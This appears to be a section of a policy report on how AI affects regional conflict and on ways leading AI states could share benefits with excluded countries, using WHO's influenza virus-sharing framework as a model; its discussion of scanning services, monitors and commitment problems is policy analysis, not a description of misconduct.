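No Cold War proxy conflict led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Patrons could also deny responsibility for what their allies did. AI could weaken several of these protections, although it might also help diplomats by improving monitoring and translation.

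Kempkey and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that regional conflicts matter much less than direct great-power conflict. However, they do not estimate the risk of direct great-power conflict, so they cannot say how the two compare. Their argument also depends on regional powers and armed groups getting AI capable enough to matter, and they do not predict when that will happen.

Who supplies the AI could matter as much as when it arrives. If the United States gave India a powerful military model and refused it to Pakistan, Pakistan could ask China for one. Each supplier might see its own delivery as restoring the balance. In a border crisis, each would also have advisers, data and perhaps servers in the conflict zone, and a strike on the servers could kill the supplier's citizens.

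## Giving the excluded a share: influenza vaccines and proposals for AI

States excluded from a rival's capability can accept the restriction in return for a share of the benefits, rather than sabotage the capability. Governments have made this kind of bargain over influenza vaccines, after a dispute that began when Indonesia refused to share its virus samples.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

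For about fifty years, countries had sent samples of new influenza viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses changed and gave vaccine makers free access to them. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia was reacting to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from an Indonesian strain. WHO had also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied the originals. Indonesia complained that poor countries were helping companies make vaccines that those countries could not afford.

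Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples, which Fidler finds legally plausible because no treaty clearly required it to share them. He is less convinced by Indonesia's appeal to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their own genetic resources. The convention mainly covers plants and animals that people have cultivated or conserved, whereas H5N1 had come from abroad and the government wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that new international health rules obliged every country to share viruses without preconditions. But those rules took effect only in June 2007, and they mention "public health information", not samples.

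Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses gave it leverage, but it also put Indonesians at risk by making it harder to track a virus that was killing them. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile, but Indonesia kept refusing. It resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

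The two sides still disagreed in 2009. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* explains that developing countries wanted the contracts for samples to cover benefits and patents, and developed countries did not. An influenza pandemic that year, in which rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, probably strengthened the developing countries' case. Indonesia's refusal may therefore not be the only reason for the agreement that followed.

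### What a vaccine maker signs

WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, not ordinary seasonal ones. A country that detects a potential pandemic virus sends a sample to WHO's laboratory network. Any company, university or institute outside the network that wants the sample must sign a contract with WHO. The 2011 text of the contract, published by WHO, lets recipients choose from a list of options.

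| Recipient | What it must choose | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs | At least two | Donate 10 per cent of pandemic vaccine production; reserve 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices; donate or reserve antivirals; license technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with or without royalties |
| Makers of other products, such as tests | One | Donate or reserve test kits; license technology; strengthen laboratories or transfer know-how in developing countries |
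| Universities and research institutes | No fixed number | Consider contributions such as training or laboratory support |

WHO can negotiate the 10 per cent for vaccines down to 5 or up to 20. Manufacturers must supply this share in "real time", as they make the doses. If a company makes 20 million doses in the first month of a pandemic, WHO gets 2 million that month instead of waiting until richer customers have theirs. But a vaccine maker can meet its minimum without donating anything if it reserves doses for WHO to buy and licenses its technology for a fair royalty.

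Recipients may normally pass the virus only to others who have signed a contract with WHO. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) includes a 2019 amendment that extends the contract to some indirect uses of samples.

Manufacturers that use the network also pay an annual contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. The framework sets the total at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, the money strengthens preparedness in countries where it is weak.

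### Fifteen years of results

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the organisation has collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 contracts. The contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 test kits.

Countries already have the laboratories and training that the money paid for. They have not yet received the promised vaccine, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011 and Covid-19 did not trigger the contracts. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year of an influenza pandemic, 11 per cent would be 440 million. At two doses each, that would protect 220 million people, less than 3 per cent of the world's population. Those doses could cover health workers in poor countries, but not most of their patients.

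A government might also block exports and prevent a willing manufacturer from keeping its promise. In the 2009 pandemic, Australia made the vaccine maker CSL meet domestic needs before shipping doses to the United States. If even a close ally had to wait, WHO might too, and arbitration would probably take longer than the first wave of infections. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has the bargaining power negotiators expected. Companies may need fewer samples than they once did, because they can make parts of a virus from its published genetic sequence.

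*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. This is a fair description of its contracts and laboratories, but nobody knows whether the system will deliver vaccine in a pandemic.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other diseases and to genetic sequences. Its text, published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets a target for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access in a pandemic to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

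None of this is in force. Members left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex. Developing countries want standard contracts that set out what users of shared viruses and data owe in return. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union opposes such contracts and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

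Developed countries are pushing for rapid and, in some versions, anonymous sharing of viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports a proposal that countries notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the developing countries' position. A delegate from a developing country told the group that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused access contracts and early benefits.

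More than 100 recipients have signed contracts under the influenza framework, which weakens the case against contracts. But the framework covers one kind of virus and a fairly small industry. Far more researchers use genetic databases, and negotiating with each of them could slow research in an emergency. Requiring full contracts from manufacturers but only simple registration from researchers might bind the manufacturers without delaying research.

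The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that members plan three more rounds by March and aim to finish by May 2027. A finished annex would not bind the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, but American manufacturers could still sign contracts themselves.

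### What AI's leaders could share, and what they would want

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that countries and companies leading in AI could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Sharing access could include giving others the results of a model's defensive work, such as software repairs, without letting them use the model directly.

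The influenza bargain works because vaccine makers need something that poorer countries have. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international agreements on sharing benefits are, in effect, deals of this kind. Most countries have nothing as useful to offer AI developers. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and Malaysia can help stop smuggling. A poor country with neither advantage can offer its market, its diplomatic support or a promise not to build dangerous AI, though the promise is worth little if the country could not build any. Deals based purely on self-interest would therefore favour countries that can help or obstruct the leaders in AI over those with the greatest need.

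The proposals differ in what the excluded would receive and how easily someone could break the promise.

| What the excluded receive | What they give up | Who could verify it | How the promise could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of AI revenue | Perhaps a rival AI programme | Financial auditors | The company moves its profits, or a government blocks payment |
| Computing power | Some control over its use | Recipients can measure it | The provider switches it off |
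| Use of a model | The privacy of their requests | Recipients can run standard tests | The provider withdraws it or supplies a weaker version |
| Scans and repairs | Details of their own systems | A monitor who plants test flaws | The provider keeps some flaws secret |
| A place in a joint project | Money, staff and perhaps national projects | Inspectors from member states | The host state takes control |
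| Benefits in return for safety commitments | Freedom to build or trade some AI | An international certifier | The leaders add unrelated conditions or break the rules themselves |
| UN training and a voice in discussions | Very little | Published budgets and records | Donors do not pay, or leaders ignore the discussions |

### Promises that are easy to withdraw

Sharing money does not spread dangerous capabilities, and a country can spend it on whatever it needs most. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company pledges a tenth of its annual profit above $100 billion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $90 billion, but if it made $300 billion, it would owe $20 billion. The commitment problem arises again here, because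 the large payment falls due only once the company has become very powerful, when it may be hardest to make it pay. A fund that already held shares in the company would be safer, though a government could still freeze those shares.

Computing power has many uses, and Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in providing it through the cloud, where the provider can adjust or withdraw access as needed. That control is also a risk for recipients. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off its newest models in an evening, and it could force a cloud provider to do the same. Chips inside the recipient's country would be harder to take back but easier to smuggle elsewhere.

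Many countries would also struggle to use extra computing power. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Skilled people also leave. Only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Cables, electricity and jobs may help such countries more than a larger allowance of chips.

Shared access to ordinary models could be redundant, because companies already sell them almost everywhere. By January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but a few countries. Sharing would add the most where companies or governments restrict access, as they do with hacking models.

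Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise can leave recipients worse off than no promise, because they may have planned around the benefit. Some conditions, such as a ban on building competing models or a duty to use one company's cloud, would also make recipients more dependent. A country should therefore be warier of a generous service it cannot replace than of a small grant it can keep.

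### Joint projects

States could run an AI project together instead of sharing the results of someone else's. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that one international institution might keep frontier AI safe and secure more easily than many separate developers would.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based project that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would give up developing it themselves, but they would share the benefits and gain a say in decisions they would otherwise have to accept. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less exclusive body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which could buy or build AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly.

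Membership would not give everyone equal access. The MAGIC proposal accepts that security may require choosing staff selectively, with background checks and tests of expertise, so a country could pay its dues and still have none of its own people working with the model.

A shareholder without physical control of a shared facility also depends on the country that hosts it. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion for a uranium enrichment plant in France and held an indirect stake of about 10 per cent. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its nuclear contracts in 1979. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have cited the episode as a reason to enrich at home, although Iran's own cancellation means that France did not simply break a promise. An AI project could reduce this dependence by keeping copies of its model in several member states, but this would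 create more targets for theft.

### Access in return for safety commitments

Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on following safety rules. Countries might otherwise stay out of an agreement for fear that it would hold back their own AI industries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others to add a penalty, under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

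This would put pressure on a country that imports most of its software, but it would do less to restrain the United States or China because they could manage without certification for longer. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, the certifier would also have to inspect the leading countries.

A government that controls access to AI might also use the conditions for other ends, asking for a vote at the UN or a mining licence as well as a safety audit. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing. Publishing the conditions in advance and letting an outside body decide whether a country meets them would make such demands harder to impose.

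### The United Nations

The UN offers excluded countries a say in AI governance more than access to AI. In July 2024 its General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution calling for help with AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. In August 2025 it set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the dialogue as one possible place to negotiate benefit sharing.

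UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global AI fund of $3 billion for training, data and affordable computing power. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network owe an annual payment under the framework because they need what the network provides. The UN has no such leverage over AI companies, and neither the resolution nor the dialogue obliges anyone to share a model.

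### Scans and repairs instead of the model

A developer could protect countries that it will not trust with a hacking model by using the model on their behalf, as Anthropic already does for some business customers. For an excluded country, the service might work as follows:

1. The country lists the systems it wants scanned, such as its tax office's software, and proves that it runs them. Without this check, it could ask for a scan of its neighbour's power grid.
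2. The developer runs the model on a copy of the software.
3. Within 7 days of finding a serious flaw, the developer reports it to the country. Within 30 days it supplies a tested repair.
4. An independent monitor publishes how often the developer meets these deadlines. The developer pays for each one it misses, from money it has deposited in advance.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The design uses a financial penalty instead, because publishing the details would expose the country to attack.

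An excluded country might need four to seven months to find the same flaw by itself, based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag. The service would give the country a fix a month after the developer found the flaw, though slow organisations would still install it late.

The monitor could check the quality of the scans by planting flaws. If scans for licensed customers found 36 of 40 planted flaws and scans for outsiders found only 24, the outsiders would almost certainly be getting a worse service. Rare omissions would be much harder to catch, and a single unreported flaw may be enough for a spy agency. If the developer secretly held back one flaw in a hundred at random, it would have a 67 per cent chance (0.99^40) of reporting all 40 planted ones.

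| Grievance | What the service would do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker defences | Repair the systems that a country submits | Systems too secret to submit, and slow installation |
| Suspicion of the licensed states | Publish deadlines and test results | Flaws that the developer keeps back |
| Dependence | Help local staff learn to check repairs | A foreign company that can stop the service |
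| Exposure of secrets | Nothing; the service creates this problem | A foreign company that has seen the country's code |
| No voice in decisions | Nothing, unless excluded countries help to choose the monitor and set the deadlines | Others still decide who may use the model |

Exposure of secrets is the hardest of these problems to fix. Scanning inside the recipient's country would protect its code but put the model's weights within reach of its government. A guarded site in a third country, with staff from both sides, might reduce both risks. The recipient could also keep its military systems out of the service and scan them with an open-weight model instead.

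Some governments already accept a similar trade. Since 2018, the US military's Cyber Command has sent teams, at the invitation of foreign governments, to look for intruders on their networks. The host gets help, and the Americans learn about the intruders' tools. China is very unlikely to give its tax software to an American company, so the proposed service would do little about the US-China rivalry, which is the most dangerous one. It would suit countries wary of the United States but not hostile to it.

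### Sharing without spreading the danger

The usual objection is that sharing gives more people the means to do harm. That risk depends on what the leaders share. Released weights cannot be taken back, and computing power can train a dangerous model as well as a useful one. Money and scans carry much less risk. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit could harm everyone.

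They also cite research suggesting that sharing technology could draw more countries into an AI race. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a lagging state, racing costs 10, and the state's chance of winning is 5 per cent. Racing is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average, so the state stays out. If shared technology raised its chance to 20 per cent, racing would be worth 20 − 10 = 10, and it would join. A payment of 15 for staying out would then be worth more than racing only if the state thought it had a better than two-in-three chance of receiving it.

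### Whether compensation makes exclusion permanent

Other critics can argue that compensation entrenches the exclusion it is meant to soften. The leaders may consider the matter settled, while recipients never develop their own skills. India raised a similar objection to the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The influenza contracts partly avoid this problem, because a manufacturer can choose to license its technology so that developing countries can make their own vaccine. A scanning service could likewise train local engineers and let their organisations apply for the model itself under published criteria. The restriction on the model could also lapse automatically once an open-weight model matched it on agreed tests, since withholding the restricted model would then protect nobody.

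By then the leaders would have a newer model, so a country that only waited would always be behind. A country with trained engineers could qualify for access or build its own defences. Such a country would be mistaken to promise never to develop strong models in return for scans, because the developer could end the scans long before the country could rebuild what it had given up.
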